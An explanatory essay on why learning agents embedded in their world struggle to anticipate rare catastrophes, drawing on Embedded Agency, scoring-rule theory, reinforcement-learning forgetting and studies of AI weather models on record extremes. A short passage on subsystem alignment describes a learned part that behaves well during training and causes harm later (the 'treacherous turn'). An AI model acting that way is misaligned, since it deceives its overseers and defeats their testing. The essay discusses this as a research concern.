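# Predicting rare catastrophes: why embedded learning agents struggle to anticipate them

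## Embedded agents and the problem of rare catastrophes

An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal, including people, animals, robots and computer programs. An embedded agent is part of its environment, smaller than that environment, and made of the same kind of parts. Every real agent is embedded, but much of the mathematical theory of rational choice describes an agent that acts on its world from outside.

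*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when that theory is applied to ordinary agents. It touches on the difficulty of events that almost never happen but do enormous damage. An agent that learns from experience has very little experience of such events, and its average accuracy, the usual measure of its success, hardly changes whether it foresees them or not.

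### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant explain embeddedness with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the entire game in his head. If he does not know which game he is playing, he can hold every possible game in his head and rule out those that don't match what he sees on the screen. He never has to think about himself, because nothing that happens in the game can change his brain.

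Alexei's counterpart in theory is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations, weights a program of length ℓ by 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> (so shorter programs count for more), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also uses the video-game comparison, since AIXI's rule for turning observations into actions stays the same whatever happens in the environment. This only works because AIXI is a different sort of thing from its world. No computer could run AIXI, although one could in principle run each of the environments it considers.

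Emmy, the other character, lives in the real world. Her environment contains her, and her decisions are simply further facts about it. She is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of her surroundings, which means that not even one of her hypotheses about the world is fully correct. And since her brain consists of the same stuff as everything else, things can happen to it. Emmy thus has four features that Alexei lacks, and each of them makes prediction harder:

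- Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels, so what she observes may already depend on what she did or predicted.
- She is smaller than her environment, so every model she can hold leaves something out.
- She can reason about herself and improve herself, so a forecast of her own future has to allow for a forecaster who will have changed by then.
- She consists of parts similar to those of her environment, so the parts with which she predicts can break down or work against her.

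Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these features as separate. Emmy can improve herself only because she has parts to improve, and a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, which would make it unclear which actions count as her output. They use a map of an unfinished road to show how a prediction can interfere with its own subject. If the construction crew sees the map and builds so as to prove it wrong, no map of the final route can be accurate. Disaster warnings can interfere with their subject in a more benign way. If a town believes a flood forecast and raises its dykes, the predicted damage doesn't happen.

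Theorists have made some progress on self-reference. A variant called reflective AIXI can include agents like itself among its hypotheses, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent approach to embeddedness. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it does not address the difficulty that an embedded agent is smaller than the world.

### Learning from examples

Suppose that Emmy wants to predict the weather. A hypothesis is a possible account of how the weather works that gives a probability to each thing she might observe. Her prior is the probability she gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. A Bayesian learner then shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted the observations well. The strongest results about Bayesian learning assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the learner gives some probability. Emmy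 isn't justified in assuming this, and AIXI isn't always either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI falls outside the class of environments that the first one considers.

Most machine-learning systems in practical use keep no explicit list of hypotheses. During training, engineers show the system examples, measure how far each prediction is from the truth, and adjust the system's internal numbers to reduce this error, called the loss. The average loss counts every case equally. During deployment, which follows training, people act on the system's predictions.

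A distribution specifies how often each kind of situation comes up. A distribution shift occurs when the situations in deployment differ from those in training. A system that learned to drive in California faces an obvious shift when it has to drive through a Norwegian winter.

The textbook argument for treating low average loss in training as evidence of good performance in deployment compares data to balls drawn from an urn. If someone puts each ball back and shakes the urn before drawing again, the draws are independent and all come from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). A fixed rule for guessing colours that does well on a large number of draws will then very probably do about as well on average on later draws.

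Demski and Garrabrant reject the urn as a model of Emmy's situation because "the world is not i.i.d." What happens on Tuesday depends on what happened on Monday, including what Emmy did. They even hesitate to use the term "distribution shift" for an embedded agent, since it seems to suggest that the absence of a shift is normal. To avoid any shift, Emmy would need an exact model of the whole future, at least as far as it matters to her goal, and she would have to run it repeatedly during training. She could then rehearse any disaster ahead of her. But the future includes Emmy, so the model would have to contain her in full detail and still fit inside her head, along with everything else in it.

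This argument removes a guarantee, but only experiments can determine how badly learners do without it. Many differences between training and deployment turn out to be harmless.

### Rare events and severe ones

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose work Demski and Garrabrant cite on this subject, defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that it must not happen even once. One of his examples is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Catastrophes also tend to be rare, partly because people go to great lengths to prevent them, but rarity is not part of the definition.

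Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. If a delivery robot drops a parcel once in every hundred trips, and each drop costs €20, the expected loss is 20 cents a trip. Once in a million trips, the robot also prints an illegible receipt, which costs €1 to correct, so the expected loss is a millionth of a euro a trip. Running somebody over is equally rare, but if we assume for this calculation that it costs €10 million, the expected loss is €10 a trip, fifty times that of the dropped parcels.

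The receipt and the accident are equally rare, so they count equally in the learner's average loss if it records only whether each trip went right or wrong. Dropped parcels count ten thousand times as much as either. An engineer trying to minimize this average will naturally work on the dropped parcels.

Christiano's definition is stricter than any calculation that assigns prices to outcomes, because no number of successful deliveries can make up for an accident. He judges a learner separately on its probability of failing catastrophically and on the reward it earns if it does not. Over a long deployment, the probability of catastrophe can become large even when the risk per trip is very small. If each trip carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of an accident, the chance that a fleet has at least one accident in a million trips is 1 − (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup>, or about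 63 percent.

Severe weather events can have little effect on a forecasting system's average error. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, note that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5 percent of the grid points in global climate simulations. If a system's errors were the same everywhere, tripling them at those points would raise its global average error by just 1 percent. The paper compares two AI weather models, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, on storms from 2021 to 2023. Their global errors were nearly the same, but GenCast was clearly better around the cyclones. Even this local score was a poor guide to peak winds, the most dangerous quantity, which GenCast underestimated by more than FourCastNet 3 did over roughly the first six days of the forecast.

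### Disasters outside and failures within

It is easy to confuse the question of whether Emmy can foresee a rare disaster in the world around her, such as a flood, with the question of whether she or her designer can foresee a rare failure of something she has learned, such as her routine for forecasting floods.

For disasters in the outside world, some of the most direct evidence again comes from weather models. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier FourCastNet model trained without the samples that contained strong tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5. The model did about as well on ordinary weather and weak cyclones as a version trained on all the data, but it failed when tested on twenty Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. A cyclone's central pressure falls as the storm gets stronger,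 and storms of this class go below 970 hectopascals, but in the model's forecasts the pressure barely went below 980. Every forecast it made for Hurricane Lee in 2023 began with the storm weakening. Nothing in the model's output indicated a problem. Having less training data cannot by itself explain the failure, because another version, trained with the strong cyclones but without an equal number of randomly chosen samples, did fairly well on the same storms.

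More recent results are more favourable to learned models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI systems with the physics-based system of the European weather centre ECMWF on record-breaking heat over land in 2022. All three produce ensembles, sets of forecasts whose spread expresses the uncertainty. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, lay above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For the AI ensembles, the share was between 9 and 21 percent. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's misses to a similar rate, but the AI systems still did better on the more demanding scores.

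Wessel and colleagues also offer an explanation for many of the earlier disappointing results. Engineers had trained the older models to minimise the squared error of a single forecast, and the forecast that does this best is the mean of all possible outcomes. When a warm day and a record-breaking one are both possible, the mean lies between them. Muted forecasts of extremes therefore follow from the training objective and do not prove that the model has failed to learn about extremes.

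These results do not yet show that learned models can predict unprecedented events. A record in this evaluation is a temperature above anything the same place had seen in the same month and at the same hour between 1979 and 2017, so the training data may well include similar heat from elsewhere or from another month. Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones across the tropics from the training data. When they removed them from only one ocean basin, the model did much better on that basin's Category 5 storms, apparently because it could draw on similar storms elsewhere. The two sets of findings are consistent if performance depends on whether the training data contain events that work in the same way as the one being predicted, wherever they occurred. Cyclone intensity remains a weak point. The newer AI models that Chalumeau and colleagues tested on storms from 2025 predicted the paths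 of most storms better than the ECMWF ensemble did, but they still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

A learned component can itself cause a rare catastrophe. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI assistant that is generally safe but might, on some rare input, suggest an action that causes large-scale harm. Training for good average performance may do little to control the probability of this. The uncertainty here is about the assistant, so knowledge of storms or floods doesn't help in judging it.

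The two questions are easily confused, probably because a single event can raise both. A meteorologist who relies on the model trained without strong cyclones may ask whether a storm will reach Category 5 and whether the model will go wrong if it does. The first question is about the Atlantic and the second is about the model, so they call for different evidence. She can learn from physics and historical records that Category 5 storms are possible, whatever the model predicts. She can also test the model on as many invented storms as she likes, though nobody can run such experiments on the Atlantic.

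Demski and Garrabrant mention rare catastrophes only in connection with learned parts, when discussing subsystem alignment, the problem of ensuring that an agent's parts do not work against each other. An agent that searches for a solution by trial and error may end up with a part that pursues its own goal. They want assurance that such a part will behave well at the few moments that matter most, which low average loss does not provide. They therefore consider research on avoiding rare catastrophes relevant, including research on "traps", states from which an agent can never recover the performance it has lost.

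Another part of the survey covers world-models, an agent's internal pictures of its environment, and deals with agents too small to hold a true hypothesis. That discussion bears on floods and cyclones, but applying it to them extends the survey's argument. The distinction between natural disasters and harm caused by a learned part of an agent matters in practice because a cyclone does not adjust its behaviour to the forecaster's tests. A learned part with a goal of its own might do so, by behaving well throughout training and causing harm only once it judges that harm would serve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

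## What data with almost no catastrophes can teach

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to run it many times and count the failures. Suppose the delivery robot makes n trips and has the same probability p of running somebody over on each of them, whatever happened on the others. It completes one trip safely with probability 1 − p, and all n trips with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 1 in 10,000, the robot is far too dangerous for any street, yet it has about a 37 percent chance of completing a test of 10,000 trips without an accident.

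A tester who has seen no accidents in n trips still needs to know how high the accident rate p could be. The usual answer is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95 percent upper bound the rule of three. After 10,000 trips without an accident, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. To bring it below one in a million, the robot needs about 3 million trips without an accident.

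The bound is an upper limit on the accident rate, not an estimate of it. A robot that could never hurt anyone and one that averages 3 accidents per 10,000 trips could both complete 10,000 trips without an accident, so the tester cannot tell them apart by counting. If an accident costs €10 million, as assumed earlier, the second robot's expected loss is €3,000 a trip.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. Their benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the engineering.com article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, showing that a car is no worse than this takes about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about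 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take close to 9 billion miles, enough to observe nearly a hundred deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the distance at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what one wants to show, and concluded that test driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence. Fleets have grown since 2016, but a larger fleet does not reduce the number of miles required.

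These figures assume that the trips are independent and that the test resembles later use. Suppose the robot makes its 10,000 trips over 40 days, 250 a day, and is perfectly safe except on icy days, when it is almost certain to hit someone. The clean record then shows only that none of the 40 days was icy. The test amounts to 40 trials, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous days is about 7 percent, or 26 days a year. Making 2,500 trips a day instead of 250 would not lower that bound. If all 40 days were in July, the record contains no information about ice. A software update causes a similar problem, because the clean record belongs to the old version.

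### The small penalty for ignoring a rare event

A learner that has to estimate the probability of an accident from examples runs into the same scarcity. Many learning systems train on the log loss, which is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A model that gave rain a 90 percent chance incurs a loss of about 0.1 if it rains, and one that gave it 1 percent incurs 4.6. The unit is the nat. If an event has true probability p and the model always assigns it probability q, the model's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable one by

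p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

A model that assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 to an accident whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 understates the danger a hundredfold, but its excess loss is only about 0.00036 nats per case. Giving a fair coin a 55 percent chance of heads would hurt hardly anyone, yet the excess loss is about 0.005 nats, fourteen times as much.

| True probability | Model's probability | Excess log loss per case (nats) | Excess squared error per case |
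|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00036 | 0.00000001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.00105 | 0.00000001 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Log loss is one of the stricter measures. If the engineer scores the same forecasts by squared error, the mistake about the coin adds roughly 250,000 times as much to the loss as the mistake about the accident, and the score is almost the same whether the model puts the accident's probability at one in a million or one in a billion.

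The penalties in the table are averages, and the actual penalty depends on whether an accident occurs. Over 10,000 cases with no accident, the complacent model does better than a perfectly accurate one by about 1 nat in total, because it gave a slightly higher probability to nothing happening. One accident would put the accurate model ahead by 3.6 nats. As calculated above, there is a 37 percent chance that a stretch of this length contains no accident and so favours the wrong model.

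More data can solve this problem when the event keeps occurring. A hundred million cases would contain about 10,000 accidents, enough for a large model to learn the accident rate accurately and much about the circumstances. But learning depends on how many accidents the data contains, and it contains few or no examples of the worst catastrophes. An embedded agent also has limited capacity. If it can represent only some of the regularities in its world, training for low average loss will favour the ones that resemble the coin.

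### The limits of scoring rules

In *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved a limit on how much any scoring rule can achieve by giving more weight to extreme outcomes. The tail of a distribution is its far end, where the most extreme outcomes lie. A scoring rule penalizes a forecaster based on the distribution she reported and what then happened. The rule is proper if she can expect the lowest penalty by reporting the true distribution. Log loss and squared error are both proper.

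Let S(A, B) be the expected penalty for reporting distribution A when outcomes really follow B. Suppose that the truth is G, and that F is some distribution with a heavier tail. Brehmer and Strokorb consider a forecaster who reports a mixture M, which consists of F with a small weight λ and of G with weight 1 − λ. They show that

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

The expression in square brackets is a fixed number, so the difference on the left shrinks towards zero as λ does. But the tail of M is as heavy as that of F for every λ above zero. A forecast can therefore be completely wrong about the tail and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to perfect.

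The proof needs only the definition of a proper rule. If outcomes followed M, no report, including G, would score better than M. A share λ of those outcomes would come from F and the rest from G. M must therefore make up on the few outcomes from F whatever it loses to G on the rest. That gain is limited because no report can score better than F on outcomes from F.

Similar reasoning applies to the opposite and usually more dangerous mistake, in which the forecast leaves out a heavy tail that really exists. Suppose a town's yearly flood stays below 5 metres, except that one year in 10,000 it reaches 20. A forecaster describes the ordinary floods perfectly but gives the 20-metre flood no probability. Meteorologists would often judge her forecast with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible height, this score takes the difference between the forecast probability that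 the flood stays below that height and what happened (1 if it stayed below, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and adds up the results over all heights. Leaving out the catastrophe raises her expected penalty by less than 0.0002 millimetres.

Asking the forecaster directly for the height of the worst possible flood doesn't help. Brehmer and Strokorb show that no scoring function makes the true answer the unique best reply in every case. Suppose one distribution of floods has a maximum of 5 metres and another has a maximum of 20. Any mixture of the two has a maximum of 20. A scoring function that worked would give "5" a better expected score than "20" under the first distribution and a worse one under the second. As the mixture shifts from the first distribution to the second, the difference between the expected scores changes steadily from one sign to the other, so for some mixture "5" scores as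 well as "20", although it is wrong.

The theorem assumes that expected scores are finite. Log loss becomes infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, although she can avoid this by giving it one in a billion. Brehmer and Strokorb also point out that practitioners seldom need the absolute maximum. They more often want a high quantile, such as the flood level that a river exceeds in one year out of a hundred, and ordinary scoring functions can assess that. But *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even with the right score, judging forecasts of rare events can take large samples.

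### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

Unlike a system trained on a fixed dataset, an agent that acts partly determines its own data. If it learns to stay away from a danger, it stops collecting examples of that danger. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), by Zachary Lipton and colleagues, describes the consequences for deep Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate how much future reward each action will bring. These networks train on random samples from a store of the agent's past experiences.

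Early in training the agent crashes often, so the store contains many crashes and the network learns to give a low value to the actions that lead to them. The agent then stops crashing. If the store holds the latest million steps and the last crash was 1.2 million steps ago, the network no longer trains on any crashes. It keeps adjusting its estimates to fit safe driving, but no data corrects its estimates for dangerous situations. Those estimates drift upwards until the agent tries the dangerous action again. It crashes and relearns to avoid the action, but later the crashes drop out of the store and the cycle repeats.

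The remedy was a second network, the fear model, with two stores of situations. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm puts the last few situations before it in a danger store. Situations further from any catastrophe go in a safe store. The fear model learns to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. The algorithm multiplies the fear model's output by a weight and subtracts the result from the value that the main network learns to predict. Because the danger store is separate, a long period of safe driving does not dilute it.

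This deals with forgetting, but the danger store is empty until the first catastrophe happens. A game-playing program can crash a few hundred times without serious harm while the store fills up, but for an agent in the real world, even one catastrophe is unacceptable by Christiano's definition.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasting offers an unusually good test of these arguments, since researchers can delete known disasters from the record and retrain the same model. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet failed on Category 5 cyclones after training without strong ones. They trained the model five times, from different random starting points, on each of five versions of the weather record from 1979 to 2015, which produced 25 models. To make the version without strong cyclones, they removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell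 below 988 hectopascals, a quarter of the data. For each starting phase, they ran 51 slightly different forecasts of each of the 20 test storms with each of the five models, or 5,100 forecasts per phase.

In one set of forecasts, the storm's pressure was already below 988 hectopascals at the start, making it more intense than any cyclone in the model's training data. The model forecast that the storm would weaken towards the range it had been trained on. A few forecasts did reach 970 hectopascals, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down. The model still predicted the storms' paths about as well as the version trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues note that a cyclone's path depends largely on the surrounding winds, which are not rare.

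The model's scores on everyday weather were normal and showed no sign of any of this. The experiment covers only one model and one type of extreme weather, and the researchers acknowledge that extending the findings to other AI models is speculation.

### Do learned models fail on record-breaking weather?

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used many more events to compare three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Like Wessel and colleagues, they measured local records against the years 1979 to 2017. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each point on the global grid separately at each time.

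The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all the data, but HRES did better than all of them on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). The AI models forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts were capped near the local maximum. Zhang and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

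Several papers from later in 2026 dispute that reading, partly because the three AI models are older and their single forecasts stay close to the mean. A forecaster who knows that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve around 35 degrees might report 35, the correct mean. She will be at least 2 degrees too low on days that turn out hotter than 37, and at least 4 degrees too low on days hotter than 39. Her error grows with the threshold although she has made no mistake. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that the pattern in Zhang and colleagues' results could arise in the same way.

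Judging forecasts only on days when a record was broken also favours models that predict records too often, because it ignores false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran a second comparison on cases where the forecast, rather than the weather, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the ranking depends strongly on the measure. HRES predicts records much more often than the AI models do, which helps it on measures that mainly penalise misses and hurts it on those that penalise false alarms more heavily. Despite this difference, all the models contained a similar amount of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model before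 comparing them, and found that GraphCast and FuXi then provided the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. However, the correction is fitted to the same data used for the comparison, so Van Velthoven and colleagues caution against assuming that forecasters could already achieve this gain on future records.

The newest comparisons avoid much of this dispute by testing ensembles. Wessel and colleagues found that the AI system WeatherNext 2 gave record heat almost the right total probability, with 0.97 records observed for every one expected from its forecasts. The ratio for the uncorrected physics-based ensemble was 1.48, so it gave records too little probability. Chalumeau and colleagues found that two AI systems in operational use had a larger advantage over the ECMWF ensemble near tropical cyclones than across the globe as a whole.

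Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the ECMWF ensemble over land in 2022. They used a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution above a threshold but includes every day, whether or not a record fell. For heat two days ahead, with the threshold at the old record, the AI systems scored between 18 and 34 percent better. When the researchers raised the threshold to two standard deviations above the record, the advantage grew to between 55 and 62 percent. The standard deviation here measures how much the month's maximum usually varies from year to year.

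The AI systems scored better overall at the higher threshold because of the days when no such heat occurred. The physics-based ECMWF ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it happened, while two of the AI systems forecast it only about two-thirds as often as it happened. On the 28 cases in the year that did exceed the threshold, three of the four AI systems had a larger tail penalty than the ECMWF ensemble, so the overall result doesn't show that the AI systems are at their best in the most extreme heat. Neighbouring cases may also belong to the same heatwave, in which case there were fewer than 28 independent events.

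The results for extreme cold are more convincing. All four AI systems did better than the ECMWF ensemble on the 203 cases beyond the higher threshold, and WeatherNext 2 had about half the ensemble's average tail penalty. The results for wind are mixed. One AI system stayed ahead of the ensemble throughout, two lost their advantage for the deepest records at longer lead times, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, did worse than the ensemble at every threshold.

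The results also depend on the choice of reference data. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, shows 5,129 crossings of the old heat records in the sample, while ECMWF's own starting fields show 3,514. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined the older single-forecast models for 2020, switching between these references reversed the ranking for temperature, but HRES kept its advantage on the intensity of observed wind records with either reference.

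Together, these studies are strong evidence that learned models can forecast beyond a local record. The evidence is much weaker for the most extreme events because, as the rule of three would lead one to expect, there have been very few of them to test on.

### Knowledge from other places and from physics

As the results on heat and cyclones suggested, a model may forecast record-breaking local weather well because its training data included similar weather elsewhere. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and Zhang and colleagues consider this a possible example. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a study of the same rainfall, calls such transfer between regions translocation. In this literature, a gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

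The experiment with missing cyclones gives some idea of how far transfer can go. Sun and colleagues also trained a model without strong cyclones from the western Pacific alone, which removed about half as many samples as the global version. This model did as well as the one trained on the full dataset on three of 13 Category 5 storms in that ocean.

However, similar pressures are not enough for transfer between different kinds of storm. The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included many pressures below 988 hectopascals, from large mid-latitude storms, but these did not prepare the model for low pressures in tropical cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released by condensing water, and the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two.

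A model can also predict a type of event well overall but its rare forms poorly. Pangu-Weather predicted tropical cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did. But *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did worse than those models on the few cyclones that abruptly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

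Knowing how a system works can also help predict events more extreme than any on record. Physics-based models, for example, solve equations of motion that hold above the historical maximum as well as below it. This kind of knowledge can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a robot's motor cannot drive it faster than walking pace, an engineer can rule out high-speed collisions without watching 3 million trips, though her conclusion is only as reliable as her understanding of the motor.

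A learner can forecast well without having picked up the mechanism. Sun and colleagues tested whether their models respected one basic relationship in a cyclone, the balance between the inward pull of low pressure and the forces that push the rotating air outwards. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, even the fully trained model violated this balance, and its violation was no smaller, within the uncertainty, than that of the model trained without strong cyclones. Yet the fully trained model forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. The researchers therefore attribute the other model's failure mainly to the missing examples, and they doubt that imposing this balance on it would have been enough to prevent the failure.

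### Reweighting and simulated disasters

If the data contain a few disasters, an engineer can give them more weight in training. With a weight of 1,000, each accident affects the average loss as much as a thousand uneventful trips. This can direct a model's limited capacity towards the cases that matter, and Sun and colleagues accept that it can help a model learn rare events that are in the training set.

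The weights also change what the model learns to predict. If the true probability is p and each accident counts w times, the forecast with the lowest weighted loss is wp/(wp + 1 − p). For p = 1 in 10,000 and w = 1,000, that is about 9 percent. Dividing the model's odds by 1,000 recovers the true odds. Reweighting doesn't add information, however. If the data contain five accidents and all five happened to involve a pedestrian with a yellow umbrella, a heavily weighted model may learn to watch for umbrellas. If the data contain no accidents, there is nothing to weight, which is why Sun and colleagues expect no help from reweighting for gray swans.

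Better records of the disasters that did happen can help more. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as the usual global weather data. It predicts intensity better than a specialised regional model, which earlier global AI systems had not done, even though its input has a much coarser resolution. The global data evidently contained information about intensity that a model could use once it had reliable examples of intense storms to learn from.

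For events absent from every record, the remaining option is to manufacture examples. Sun and colleagues are sceptical of generative AI models for this purpose, because nobody had yet shown that such models can produce realistic extremes beyond those in their own training data. They consider physics-based simulators more promising, especially with methods that concentrate computing time on the simulations already heading towards an extreme. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, start from real storms instead. They use a weather model through which they can calculate how a small change in today's conditions alters the later forecast, and they adjust the starting conditions step by step until the storm becomes the one they want. Hurricane Fiona travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. After small changes to its starting conditions, the simulated Fiona turned west towards the coast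 of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. (Adversarial training applies a similar search to the failures of the learned system itself.)

Simulated disasters help only if the simulator reproduces the disaster accurately, so somebody must already understand the mechanism well enough to build it. They also don't show how often real disasters occur. A model trained on simulated cyclones may learn how one turns towards New York, but the number of examples reflects how many the researchers chose to make. If a tenth of the training cases contain such a storm, the model will predict them far too often until someone corrects its probabilities. That correction requires the true rate, and a record without any such storms provides only an upper bound on it.

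## What Bayesian prediction guarantees when the world is larger than the learner

A record without a disaster limits how frequent that disaster can be, and anything more Emmy believes about its probability comes from her prior. Bayesian theory gives her one guarantee that holds for any data, even if all her hypotheses are wrong. But this guarantee applies to her total error, and all of that error can come from a single catastrophe in one day.

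### A limit on total loss

Think of each hypothesis h as an expert who announces probabilities, and of the prior π(h) as Emmy's initial trust in that expert. Let h(x) be the probability that the expert gives to a whole sequence of observations x. Emmy averages the experts, weighted by her trust, so she gives the sequence the probability

P(x) = Σ π(h) h(x),

where the sum runs over all the experts. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, and P(x) ≥ π(h) h(x). Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

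−log P(x) ≤ −log h(x) + log(1/π(h)).

The left side is Emmy's total log loss, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations. The first term on the right is the expert's total log loss. Emmy's loss can therefore exceed the expert's by at most log(1/π(h)), however long the sequence is. Demski and Garrabrant call this relative bounded loss. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, each about 0.69 nats. Emmy's loss can exceed that of an expert with a prior of 1/8 by at most 3 bits, and that of an expert with a prior of one in a million by at most about 20 bits.

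Bayes' rule produces this result by shifting Emmy's trust among the experts. Whenever an expert gives a higher probability than she does to what then happens, her trust in that expert rises in the same proportion. If the expert's lead over her in total log score gets close to log(1/π(h)), her trust is close to 1 and her forecasts are nearly the same as the expert's.

A mixture with more experts gives a broader guarantee. The Solomonoff prior is the widest mixture that theorists usually consider. It gives each sequence the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, produces output beginning with that sequence when random coin flips determine its program. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the weight that AIXI uses. The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most about the length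 of the shortest program for that predictor. A weather model that fits into a million bits can therefore beat the mixture by at most roughly a million bits over all time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this holds even if the world is not computable, since the comparison is only with computable predictors.

### A catastrophe on day 1,000

Suppose Emmy has just two hypotheses: that a catastrophe will never happen, and that it will happen on day 1,000. The second is true, but she gave it a prior of only 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million.

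For 999 days, both hypotheses correctly predict an uneventful day with certainty, so Emmy's trust in each stays the same and her loss is zero. On the morning of day 1,000, she still gives the catastrophe a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>. When it happens, she loses 20 bits in one day, which is the total loss the bound allows. From day 1,001 on, her predictions are perfect.

Emmy's average loss over the 1,000 days is 0.02 bits, the same as that of a forecaster who gave 98.6 percent every day to something that always happened. If the catastrophe costs €10 million, Emmy's expected loss on the last morning is about €9.50, so she would not spend €10 to prevent it.

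A similar bound covers the cost of decisions. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, scales the loss on each day to lie between 0 and 1. If someone who knew the true hypothesis would lose nothing, a Bayesian who gave it the prior π(h) can expect to lose at most 2 ln(1/π(h)) in total. For a prior of 2<sup>−20</sup>, that is about 27.7. If a loss of 1 stands for a catastrophe, the guarantee would tolerate 27 catastrophes. A finite total is a real achievement over an infinite future, but Christiano's definition of a catastrophe doesn't allow even one. Hutter himself notes that, after a fixed number of observations, total bounds guarantee nothing about the next one. (Here the date is a matter of chance, but an expert with its own goal could choose when to be wrong.)

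The example is extreme because nothing that happens in the first 999 days has any bearing on the catastrophe. Suppose instead that the catastrophe is a dam failure, and that Emmy checks a crack in the dam every evening. Under "never", the crack is equally likely to look wider or not. Under the other hypothesis, it widens every day until the dam breaks. Each time Emmy sees that the crack is wider, the odds in favour of the true hypothesis double.

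| Evening of day | Total loss without the crack (bits) | Total loss with the crack (bits) | Probability of the true hypothesis with the crack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 19 | 50% |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 99.9999% |
| 999 | 0 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | almost 100% |

The prior and the total loss are the same in both cases, but with the crack Emmy makes nearly all her errors in the first three weeks, when they do little harm, and she then has more than two years to repair the dam. The bound is therefore useful against rare disasters if ordinary days provide evidence about them.

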